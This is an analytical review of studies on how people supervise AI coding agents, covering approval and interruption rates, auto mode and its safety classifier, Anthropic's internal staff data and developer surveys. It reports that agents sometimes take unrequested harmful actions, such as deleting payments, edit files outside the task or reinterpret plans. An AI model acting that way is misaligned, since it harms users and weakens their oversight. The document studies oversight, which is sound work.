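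Liu and colleagues also found that the agent initiated 87% of model calls. This figure mostly reflects the number of calls per turn rather than the agent's autonomy, because only the first call in each turn counts as the user's. A more revealing finding is that the agent spent 80% of the time waiting for the user in the median session with several turns. The logs contain no text, so they can't show whether the user was checking the result, doing other work or taking a break. The study also gives no approval or interruption rates, so of Anthropic's figures, it supports only those on turn length.

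The longest turns are only slightly longer in newer data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. By September 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn in the collection lasted almost an hour. *AI Agent Autonomy* (Jellyfish Research, the research arm of a software vendor) reports a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, but for whole Claude Code sessions rather than single turns.

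Anthropic concludes that people grant models less autonomy than the models could handle, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Turn length is weak evidence for this, because many turns are short only because the user asked for something small, however much they trust the agent. The slow growth of the longest turns is somewhat better evidence, since METR's time horizons rose several-fold during 2026. But turns also get shorter when agents work faster or divide work among helpers, and neither change reduces autonomy.

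### From approving each action to watching

In the study, more experienced Claude Code users auto-approved actions more often and also interrupted more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

In Anthropic's interpretation, beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. If so, supervision changes with experience but doesn't weaken. That would be good news, because the rise in auto-approve alone could equally be a sign of neglect.

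The API data show a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

The change with experience may also have other explanations, one being that the people who keep using the product differ from those who stop. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, five months before publication, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been more likely to auto-approve and to interrupt from their first week. The curves pool all accounts at each level of experience, so they don't show whether people changed or cautious people left. Comparing the same users' tenth and 750th sessions would help show how much of the difference is learning. The comparison would still have to account for changes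 in the models and the product, because nobody could reach 750 sessions until late in the period.

Harder tasks could also explain part of the rise in interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges this and found that people interrupt more as tasks become more complex. Auto-approve may have risen simply because some users took a while to change the default setting.

The simplest form of Anthropic's interpretation is that people interrupt more only because they have switched to auto-approve. A little arithmetic makes this unlikely. Suppose that users interrupt a share m of turns when they approve actions manually and a share a when they don't, and that experience changes only how often they use each setting. With auto-approve in 20% of sessions at first and 40% later, and equally many turns in both kinds of session, we get

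0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

The solution is m = 1% and a = 21%, which means users would have to interrupt about a fifth of auto-approved turns and almost none of the others. Something else probably also raises the rate, perhaps users' skill at spotting trouble, harder tasks or differences in who keeps using the agent.

Longer runs also justify more interruptions, because a smaller concern is enough reason to stop the agent when more work is at stake. And experienced users don't always interrupt often. The early adopters in SWE-chat interrupted only 4.5% of turns, about the same rate as beginners in Anthropic's data. Different definitions could explain this, but the result is still a reason not to treat a 9% interruption rate as a sign of expertise.

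### Why people interrupt and why Claude stops

Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons. The most common were these:

| Why people interrupt Claude | Share | Why Claude stops itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
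| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The listed reasons cover 68% of interruptions and 92% of Claude's stops. Many interruptions have nothing to do with an error, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how often an agent makes mistakes. In 14% of interruptions, the user had enough help or wanted to take over the next step, and in another 5% the user had changed the goal.

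The largest group resembles the developer's stop in the database example. When Claude stops on its own, it also does so more often for planning than for permission, asking people to choose an approach about three times as often as it asks them to approve an action.

Anthropic then compared how often Claude asked questions and how often people interrupted it, by task complexity, in 500,000 sessions. Both increased with complexity, but Claude's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect the count.

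The caution is justified, because even an agent with no sense of its uncertainty would ask more on harder tasks. An agent that stops to ask after one action in fifty, chosen at random, will ask in about 18% of turns that would otherwise run to ten actions and in about 40% of turns that would otherwise run to 25. The rate more than doubles because the longer turns contain more chances to ask.

To judge the timing of an agent's questions, researchers would need to know how often an answer changed what the agent did next, and how often the agent made an error that a question would have prevented. Counts of questions don't show either of these. Interruptions to provide missing context are partial evidence of preventable errors, since in some of those cases the agent could have asked and didn't, while in others it had no way to know that anything was missing.

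Baumann and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion, that agents rarely stop to ask users for clarification. The two findings can both be true. People interrupt fewer than one turn in ten, so an agent can ask more often than people interrupt and still ask rarely. SWE-chat also includes other companies' agents, which may ask less than Claude does.

### Corrections after the agent has stopped

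People mostly correct agents by letting them finish, looking at the result and then objecting, rather than by interrupting. In SWE-chat, users pushed back in another 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure in their next message. Interruptions made up only about one in eleven corrective inputs. A language model did most of this classification, and its category of corrections includes minor ones, but labelling errors could not explain such a large difference.

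Users also discard a lot of what agents write. Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of agent-written code ended up in users' commits, the saved versions of a project. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the committed code. They note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. The distinction matters more now that such sessions have grown from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

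One version of Copilot completely separates the agent's work from the developer's corrections. A developer assigns it a task on GitHub, and it works alone on a remote computer, then submits a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The developer can then start another round of work by writing a comment to the agent. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 of these pull requests from August to November 2025, all in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars.

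In 58% of cases, nobody gave the agent further instructions. Where someone did, the median was two rounds. The first round of extra work was on average about 21 steps and eight minutes shorter than the original run. Sohail and colleagues read 20 cases closely to find out why. Most comments asked for something specific, such as a different implementation, a refined requirement or a bug fix. In some cases the developer had to repeat guidance, or reassigned the task and let the agent start from scratch.

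| | Pull requests | Accepted | Closed without acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further instructions | 4,376 | 62% | 38% |
| At least one further instruction | 3,205 | 78% | 22% |

Intervening may not account for all of the 16-percentage-point difference in success, because developers choose which pull requests to comment on. Of the 2,356 they closed without accepting, 70% had no request for the agent to make changes. Some of those were probably beyond repair, and others may have been experiments or no longer needed. The comparison doesn't show what commenting on them would have achieved.

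Developers added their own changes to 38% of the accepted pull requests that had no further instructions. About 22% of all 7,581 pull requests were accepted with neither further instructions nor human changes to the code, and someone may have reviewed even these carefully.

These data are a year old, but people still send the agent back to work. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers the same Copilot agent up to September 2026. Pull request comments that mention the agent start 29.5% of its sessions, reviews start 12.8%, and assigned tasks start 18%.

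### What people approve and what they refuse

Writers on agents often repeat that users approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which mentions it in passing and gives no sample size or definition. Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

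A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97% of the proposed actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Usage records don't show whether the 3% that people refuse are the harmful ones. Anthropic believes many users approve by reflex. Its best evidence is an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands the researchers had planted.

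The contrast with plans still suggests that people say no mainly when one decision determines a lot of later work. A plan describes many steps at once in ordinary language, and users see it before the agent has done any work that a rejection would waste. Users also see far fewer plans than permission prompts. Rejecting a plan may often just mean asking for a revision, so the 39% rejection rate is not the share of plans that were bad.

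Beginners may well step in more often than experienced users once refusals are counted, even though they interrupt less. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, and Anthropic doesn't say whether such a refusal counts as an interruption. If it doesn't, and a turn contains five approval prompts, a user who refuses 7% of prompts would refuse at least one in about 30% of turns. With a refusal rate of 3%, the figure would be about 14%. Refusals probably cluster in a few turns, which would lower both numbers.

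Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules were very broad, and some allowed any Python program to run, which amounts to allowing nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still received.

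The February figures on auto-approve are also out of date because Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier reviews actions that could do damage and blocks the ones it classifies as too risky. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Letting the agent act without asking is no longer much of a sign of trust, since it now happens unless the user chooses otherwise.

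To support the change, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference is suggestive, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from a model, and flagged sessions are unusual by definition. The result is better evidence that manual approval lets serious mistakes through than that auto mode would have prevented more than half of them.

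### Who makes which decisions

Approvals and interruptions show when a person steps in, but not who decides what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines that question using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026.

A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions.

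The split fits the approval figures, since people reject many plans but few single actions. It also affects how much the agent does by itself. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

However, the percentages weight every decision equally. Choosing a file to edit counts as much as choosing to delete 312 payments, which the classifier would presumably have labeled as execution. So a person can make most of the planning decisions in a session and still miss the most important decision. The classifier also uses only the transcript, so it misses anything the user decided beforehand or silently accepted.

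Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depends on how precisely users give directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether they correct Claude more than Claude corrects them. It is separate from programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and noticing a case the script gets wrong.

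Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and each prompt from an expert to about 12. Much of this difference comes from the work itself. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9% more actions. Together, the steps added about 40%, compared with 140% before these controls.

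Anthropic used two measures of success. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. The looser measure also counted partial success and didn't require such evidence. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript showed clear signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. The rates below are adjusted for the kind of task and user.

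| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Working in software matters less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

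The main weakness is that Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and if those tests pass, they also provide the hard evidence needed for verified success. A session that goes badly can also make the user look less expert, because Claude ends up correcting them. Anthropic sees a similar problem with managers, who had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupation, perhaps because they are more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted.

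Novices also do worse on the looser measure, which depends less on tests and confirmations, so part of the gap is probably real. People who know the subject may also notice a wrong result sooner. To tell how much of the gap comes from expertise and how much from the way the classifier works, researchers would need to measure expertise outside the session, for example with a short test beforehand, and check whether the finished work did what it was meant to do.

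## What one AI company's records of its own staff show

The logs of Claude Code and Copilot cover only what happens in a session, not the user's job, what else the user is doing or how many other agents are waiting for an answer. An employer can find out all of this. Anthropic has published two studies of its own staff, in December 2025 and October 2026, that combine agent logs with surveys and interviews. The second also uses company records such as calendars.

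### The 2025 baseline

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. It counted Claude's actions and employees' messages, and rated each task from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (weeks or months of expert work).

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
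| Messages from the employee | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Anthropic concludes that Claude needed less oversight. The fall in messages is more striking because tasks got harder, which would normally require more human input. But the number of messages would also fall if staff gave less help, whether or not Claude needed it. Claude Code was also new in early 2025, so part of the change may come from staff learning to write fuller instructions. The first row of the table gives the longest run in each transcript, so typical runs were shorter.

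Staff still supervised most of their agents' work. More than half of the 132 engineers and researchers surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, though some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking and others only light checking. In interviews, 53 of them explained how they chose what to hand over. They preferred tasks that were much quicker to check than to do. Some did tasks themselves because explaining their team's code to Claude would have taken longer. A security engineer recalled a clever proposal from Claude whose danger only someone with experience would have noticed.

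Most people kept high-level design for themselves, but the share of transcripts about design or planning rose from 1% to 10% over the six months.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

The second study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), is much broader. It draws on personnel records, agent logs, calendars, Slack messages, the scorecards that managers fill in after job interviews, and conversations with 17 employees, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents (those that employees start and steer) worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

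For someone who works 40 hours a week, the ratio works out to 240 agent hours a week. That could be six agents running throughout the working day, or one or two running around the clock. Six is about as many as one person can manage in the earlier fan-out example, even with perfect timing. One or two agents running around the clock may need attention only a few times a day. The ratio also varies widely between teams. In research it was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

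Commits per engineer also rose, to 5.1 times the December 2025 level, according to the same summary. If engineers had once spent a fifth of their time reviewing code, and each commit still took as long to review, reviewing five times as many would fill their whole week. So either reviews have become shorter, or agents now do part of them, or the commits are smaller. Human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

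One result suggests that code quality has not fallen. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. Adopters added much more code after they started using agents, and engineers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than code that people wrote. This is mildly reassuring, but somebody has to notice a fault before removing the faulty code, so weaker checking could also keep the rate low. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the engineers chose when to adopt agents.

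### How long it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, explains the calculation. It starts with the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces, in an average session. It then assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so that

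reading hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60) = tokens / 20,000

The last column of this table works backwards from the published hours to the amount of text.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens per person per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 860,000 |
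| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 8.5 million |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer who read nonstop could get through only about 40% of the text. Someone in marketing would need almost a third of the week to read all of it.

These figures are rough. People read code more slowly than prose, and checking takes longer than reading, but much of what an agent writes doesn't need to be read, such as abandoned drafts or comments on its own progress. The conclusion still holds for engineers, because even if they could safely skip nine tenths of the output, reading the rest would take 42 hours a week.

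So engineers can't check agents by reading everything, and have to choose what to look at. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading randomly chosen passages would cover about 2.4% of the output. They would have a 2.4% chance of seeing a mistake that appears in one place, and a 70% chance of seeing at least one instance of a mistake that appears in 50 scattered places.

Both kinds of mistake occurred in the database example. The wrong performance times affected every summer booking, so checking twenty bookings was enough to find them. A single command among hundreds deleted the payments, and the developer would almost certainly have missed it in a random sample. Spot checks work well for repeated errors, but to catch a rare, harmful action a person needs a more specific check, such as an approval prompt for deletions or a test that counts the payments.

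### How long agents wait for people

The October study's most widely repeated figure is that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person's input.

The wording of press accounts changes the meaning of the 80% figure. The body of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, refers to elapsed time, but the summary on the same page gives 80% as the share of "session delays" that come from waiting for people, which would be a different quantity. If a ten-hour session includes one hour of delays, 48 minutes of which are due to a person, people cause 80% of the delay but only 8% of the session's length. The headline of Fortin (2026), *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, doesn't mention sessions, which makes the figure seem to cover the company's autonomous agents as well.

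The number is plausible because it matches the Copilot data, in which the agent also waited for 80% of the median session with several turns. It is harder to tell whether the waiting matters.

Elapsed time includes hours when nobody is at work. Suppose an agent works for three hours and 45 minutes without a pause, then asks a question just as its user goes home at six. If the user answers at nine the next morning, the agent has waited for 15 hours, or 80% of the total. The six-to-one ratio suggests that such gaps are common. If the ratio counts only the hours when agents are working, and agents wait for 80% of all session time, an average employee has 1,200 session hours a week, equivalent to about seven sessions open day and night.

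An idle agent may also cost very little, since the model uses almost no computing power while it waits and starting another session is easy. In the earlier example, agents work for 30 minutes and then need six minutes of attention. A person with six agents is fully occupied, and five are working at any moment. With 25 agents, each spends two hours waiting for and receiving attention after every 30 minutes of work, so it is idle 80% of the time. But five are still working at any moment, and output is the same. The person's attention limits output in both cases, so the extra agents only add idle time. Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

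Waiting matters when someone needs the result. An unanswered question can hold up a whole team if it is about a release, but nobody if it is about an optional chart. The agents give little indication of which questions are urgent. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they have cut a finger.

Hochstein connects this to an older idea from automation research, that a machine needs a model of what people are doing and what they intend in order to work well with them. Without such a model, an agent can't judge whether its question is worth an interruption. Misjudging this does more harm as the number of agents grows. If ten questions are waiting, each takes six minutes to answer and all seem equally urgent, the one that is urgent will wait 27 minutes on average, whereas a reliable label would let the user answer it first.

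Reducing the 80% is therefore a poor goal in itself. A manager could lower it by having staff run fewer agents, or by pressing them to answer faster and think less. It would be more useful to measure how long important questions wait during working hours.

### Meta-work

Anthropic's employees have responded with more meta-work, which Wilmers and colleagues describe as building visibility tools and monitoring agent pipelines. Hochstein picks out several examples from the study:

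- One agent sorts the requests that other agents send, so that the person sees the important ones first.
- People write detailed specifications for runs that involve several agents.
- They have one agent review another's output.
- They give agents performance reviews.

Most of this is planning and checking at a higher level. A person who writes a specification for ten agents makes one plan instead of ten, and a person who sets up a reviewing agent checks a sample of its verdicts instead of the code. The gain can be large, but so can the damage, because a gap in the specification affects all ten runs. A sorting agent can also rank a serious question last, where the person may never see it.

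Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. The infrastructure team had the highest share, at 29%. These are shares of sessions, not of working time, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, describes the 22% as a share of employees' time. The share of time could be higher or lower, because an employee who watches a dashboard for an hour without asking Claude anything adds no session, while a two-minute request to sort some messages adds one. The count also doesn't measure results, so a session spent on a monitor that never catches a mistake counts as much as any other.

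Some of the planning happens away from the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the increase is due to the company's growth, but technical staff who manage nobody also spend 16% more time in meetings. They may be making more decisions together while agents write the code. But an agent can't use a decision that nobody wrote down. Wilmers and colleagues found that, for similar reasons, work in unlogged meetings and private messages is "invisible, confusing, and discouraged" at Anthropic.

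Hiring decisions are further evidence of which work the company still wants people for. Managers now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on technical knowledge. Juniors fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Hochstein interprets this to mean that agents can replace juniors at well-defined tasks, but that managers don't yet trust them to show the judgment or independence of a senior engineer. Hiring decisions are stronger evidence than survey opinions because managers have to live with the results, but they still only reflect what managers believe about agents, which can be wrong.

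### The R&D Automation Index

None of these figures directly measures how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes a measure of how much AI research and development AI itself performs. It also covers how well people can oversee agents and step in, and how the company divides its computing power.

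The first of these is the R&D Automation Index, which rates work from level 0 to level 5. Higher levels mean that AI does more and people do less. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's research and development was at level 4, none was at level 5, and the rest was at level 3 or below.

Nothing was at the top level, so people presumably still had some part in even the most automated work. The staff study suggests that this part is deciding what to work on, writing the specification and judging whether the result is good enough. Anthropic found a similar division among its customers, who make most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions.

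The level of automation is a poor guide to how much human time a project needs. One level 4 project might need a person for five minutes, to choose the question. Another might need two days, because the result is surprising and someone has to check whether it is real. The work that people still do also limits how much faster the whole project can get, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If that work used to take a tenth of the project's time and still takes as long, the project can become at most ten times faster, even if agents finish the rest instantly. A company can therefore move a lot of work up to level 4 and still have researchers with no time to spare.

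The index, like the counts of planning and execution decisions, depends on how much weight each item gets. A hundred routine experiments and one decision about which model to train next are not equally important.

### A company studying its own product

Anthropic sells the agents it is studying. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covers an earlier study, points out that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the October study's motives and framing because Anthropic was expected to list its shares as soon as November. Even the findings about overloaded staff don't clearly go against the company's interest, because they suggest that its agents produce more than people can keep up with.

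Anthropic's 2025 survey was not anonymous, and about half of the respondents had answered an open invitation, which probably attracted keen users. METR (2026) criticised a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February 2026 risk report, as weak evidence because of its size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. Counts of agent hours and tokens avoid these problems. Meta-work shares and automation levels only partly avoid them, because they depend on how a person or model classifies the work.

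METR, an outside organisation, checked some of Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with extensive access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures such as the automation index, which would be a real improvement if they can publish what they find.

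Anthropic's staff are also unusual. They get new models early, know them well and mostly work on software. According to the 2025 study itself, its findings probably don't apply elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude also described reduced hiring and new roles organised around AI. But these companies are Anthropic's customers, so they are not an independent comparison.

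Figures from other AI companies measure different things. OpenAI has data on how many agents its staff run at once and how often agents complete research tasks without help. These data are consistent with people supervising many agents and still having to step in often, but they can't confirm the six-to-one ratio or the 80%. *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR gained access to nonpublic information about internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a comparison across companies is at least possible. For now, *When AI Builds AI*, from the research centre CSET, notes that public evidence on how far AI has automated its own development depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

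## What developers and other users say and do when they supervise agents

Logs and company records show when people step in, but rarely what people were looking at or why they left the agent alone. To find that out, researchers have to watch people work or ask them. Three research groups did this in 2026 with developers and other regular users of agents, and Anthropic interviewed people at companies in many industries.

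### Seven stages of supervision

Park and colleagues held a 90-minute video session with each of 19 developers, who all had at least three years' experience. The developers spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own project, using their usual agent and thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers drafted a framework after eight sessions, compared it with each of the remaining 11, and dropped one stage and added one loop.

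| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next | Closest part of Sheridan's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down the goal, the limits and what counts as success | Monitor or Wait | Plan and the first round of Teach |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and intermediate results | Wait or Review, or a stop and a new Plan | Monitor |
| Wait | Does something else while the agent runs | Monitor or Review | None |
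| Review | Reads the finished code, runs tests, tries the new feature | Teach, Manual Fix, Update Assets or the next task | Part of Monitor |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or Wait | Later rounds of Teach |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the work by hand | Review | Part of Intervene |
| Update Assets | Adds lessons to files that guide later runs | The next Plan | Learn |

The main loop runs from Review to Teach, then through Monitor or Wait back to Review. A shorter loop runs between Review and Manual Fix. Both continue until the developer is satisfied. Developers can also repeat Plan, Monitor or Review on its own. They may revise a plan several times with an AI model before the run starts, send the agent extra instructions while watching it, or check a result in several ways. One participant counted the passing tests, then tried out the feature by clicking around in it.

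The biggest change from Sheridan's stages is that the first round of teaching is now part of planning, because an agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language. The Wait stage is new because agents can work long enough for people to turn to something else. One participant used the time to plan another task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Sheridan's Learn stage was about what the supervisor remembered, but these developers wrote lessons into files for the agent to use.

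Interrupting no longer has its own stage. It is now mainly the route from Monitor back to Plan, which developers take when they see a fundamental problem. This fits the SWE-chat logs, in which people corrected agents far more often after a turn than during one. The 40-minute tasks may also have made interruptions rarer, because waiting for a short run to finish takes little time. Park and colleagues also showed Sheridan's framework to the participants before the participants drew their diagrams, which could have influenced how they divided up their work.

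### Three demands and three strategies

Park and colleagues then applied the framework to discussions on Reddit. They selected 102 threads, with 12,912 comments, from 41,757 posts made in three developer communities between May and August 2026. In the first 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. A third of these passages were about Review, 18% were about Plan, and only 7% were about Monitor. These shares show what people write about, which isn't necessarily how they spend their time.

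The developers described three demands that continue through a whole task. First, they have to keep the agent's work in line with what they meant, because agents reinterpret plans, change the criteria for success or add work that nobody requested. Correcting an agent repeatedly can make this worse, because over a long session it starts to build on its own earlier assumptions. Second, they have to look after the quality of the code, which can do what they asked and still be repetitive or hard to maintain. Third, they have to keep understanding a project that they are no longer writing themselves.

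Developers used three strategies to manage these demands. The first was to put more effort into planning. One developer writes a "change contract" before each task, which lists the files the agent may change, the expected behaviour and what it must leave alone. Another writes one line defining the task as done when a particular test passes and nothing outside a particular file has changed. A list of changed files will then reveal any change outside the task. Some developers ask the agent to interview them until it has no more questions. Others have two models write competing plans and look for gaps where the plans disagree.

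Some developers reported that a good plan let an agent run for days or finish a task in a single pass. These accounts come from people keen enough to discuss their methods at length, and they may have chosen easier tasks for their longest runs. Park and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether more planning reduces later corrections.

The second strategy is to share the supervision with other agents. Developers have one agent review another's code, often using a model from a different company in the hope that it will have different blind spots. Some run separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a reviewer with too broad a task tends to give generic advice. One developer built a relay that passes messages between two agents and freezes if anything unusual happens, so that a person can look. Developers also do some of the work themselves, because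 a small edit can take longer to describe than to make. One periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent to "keep the map in my head".

The third strategy is to turn repeated corrections into something permanent, such as a file of past mistakes, a test or a hook, which is a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. Written guidance is only part of the text the model receives, and the model may give it little weight, but a hook runs every time. One developer's hook runs the most relevant test after each edit, so the agent can detect a problem before it makes more edits. Such a check takes almost none of the person's time, so under the square-root rule it can run far more often than a person could check.

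### Why developers step in

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They recruited some through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and the rest through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They paid US$6 for each valid response, which attracted many bad ones. Of 583 submissions, they removed 122 for reasons such as failed attention checks and duplicates, and another 251 because the respondent finished in under 13 minutes. They removed seven more after reading them individually, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

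Three quarters of the responses from social media failed the screening, compared with 13% of those from Prolific. The time limit came from a statistical model that separated rushed responses from careful ones, so it probably removed some honest fast readers. But the main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, so the screening is less likely to have produced them. Half of the remaining respondents used agents daily, and almost two thirds lived in the United States.

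Respondents could choose several reasons for intervening:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

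The most common reasons concern the developer's intent, while fewer developers mentioned danger. But when Wu and colleagues asked where agents should stop and check in, the most popular answer was before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%), while 57% of developers wanted a check-in when instructions were ambiguous. This difference makes sense because misread tasks are common but usually fixable afterwards, whereas a bad change to a live system may be impossible to undo.

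Experience also seems to influence which check-ins people want. Of the developers who had intervened because an agent misread a task, 66% wanted the agent to stop when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. For runs that took too much time or money, the figures were 63% and 20%. But an agent that doesn't notice an ambiguity won't ask about it, so people will still have to catch some misreadings themselves.

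How much freedom an agent gets depends more on the developer than on the kind of work. Respondents rated the autonomy they give agents from 1 to 5 in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities about 2%. Testing received a 4 or 5 from 53% of developers and planning from 34%, but every activity had ratings across the whole scale. Ratings may differ little between activities partly because many agents apply the same permissions to a whole session or project. The other 70% of the variation includes each developer's own preferences for particular activities, as well as measurement error, so the 2% may understate how much the task matters.

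### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues also asked developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of the developers, 21% said they often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, and 36% said the same about using the internet, outside services or connected tools. For at least one of the seven types, 64% said they often did this.

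Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, slightly less than the 67% among the rest. Chance could easily explain this gap, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. If 67% is correct for the less careful reviewers, the results are compatible with a rate of about 45% to 74% for the careful ones.

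A developer who reads every deletion request but always lets the agent search the web counts towards the 61%, so the figure doesn't show that six in ten careful developers approve dangerous commands without checking them. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can be sensible.

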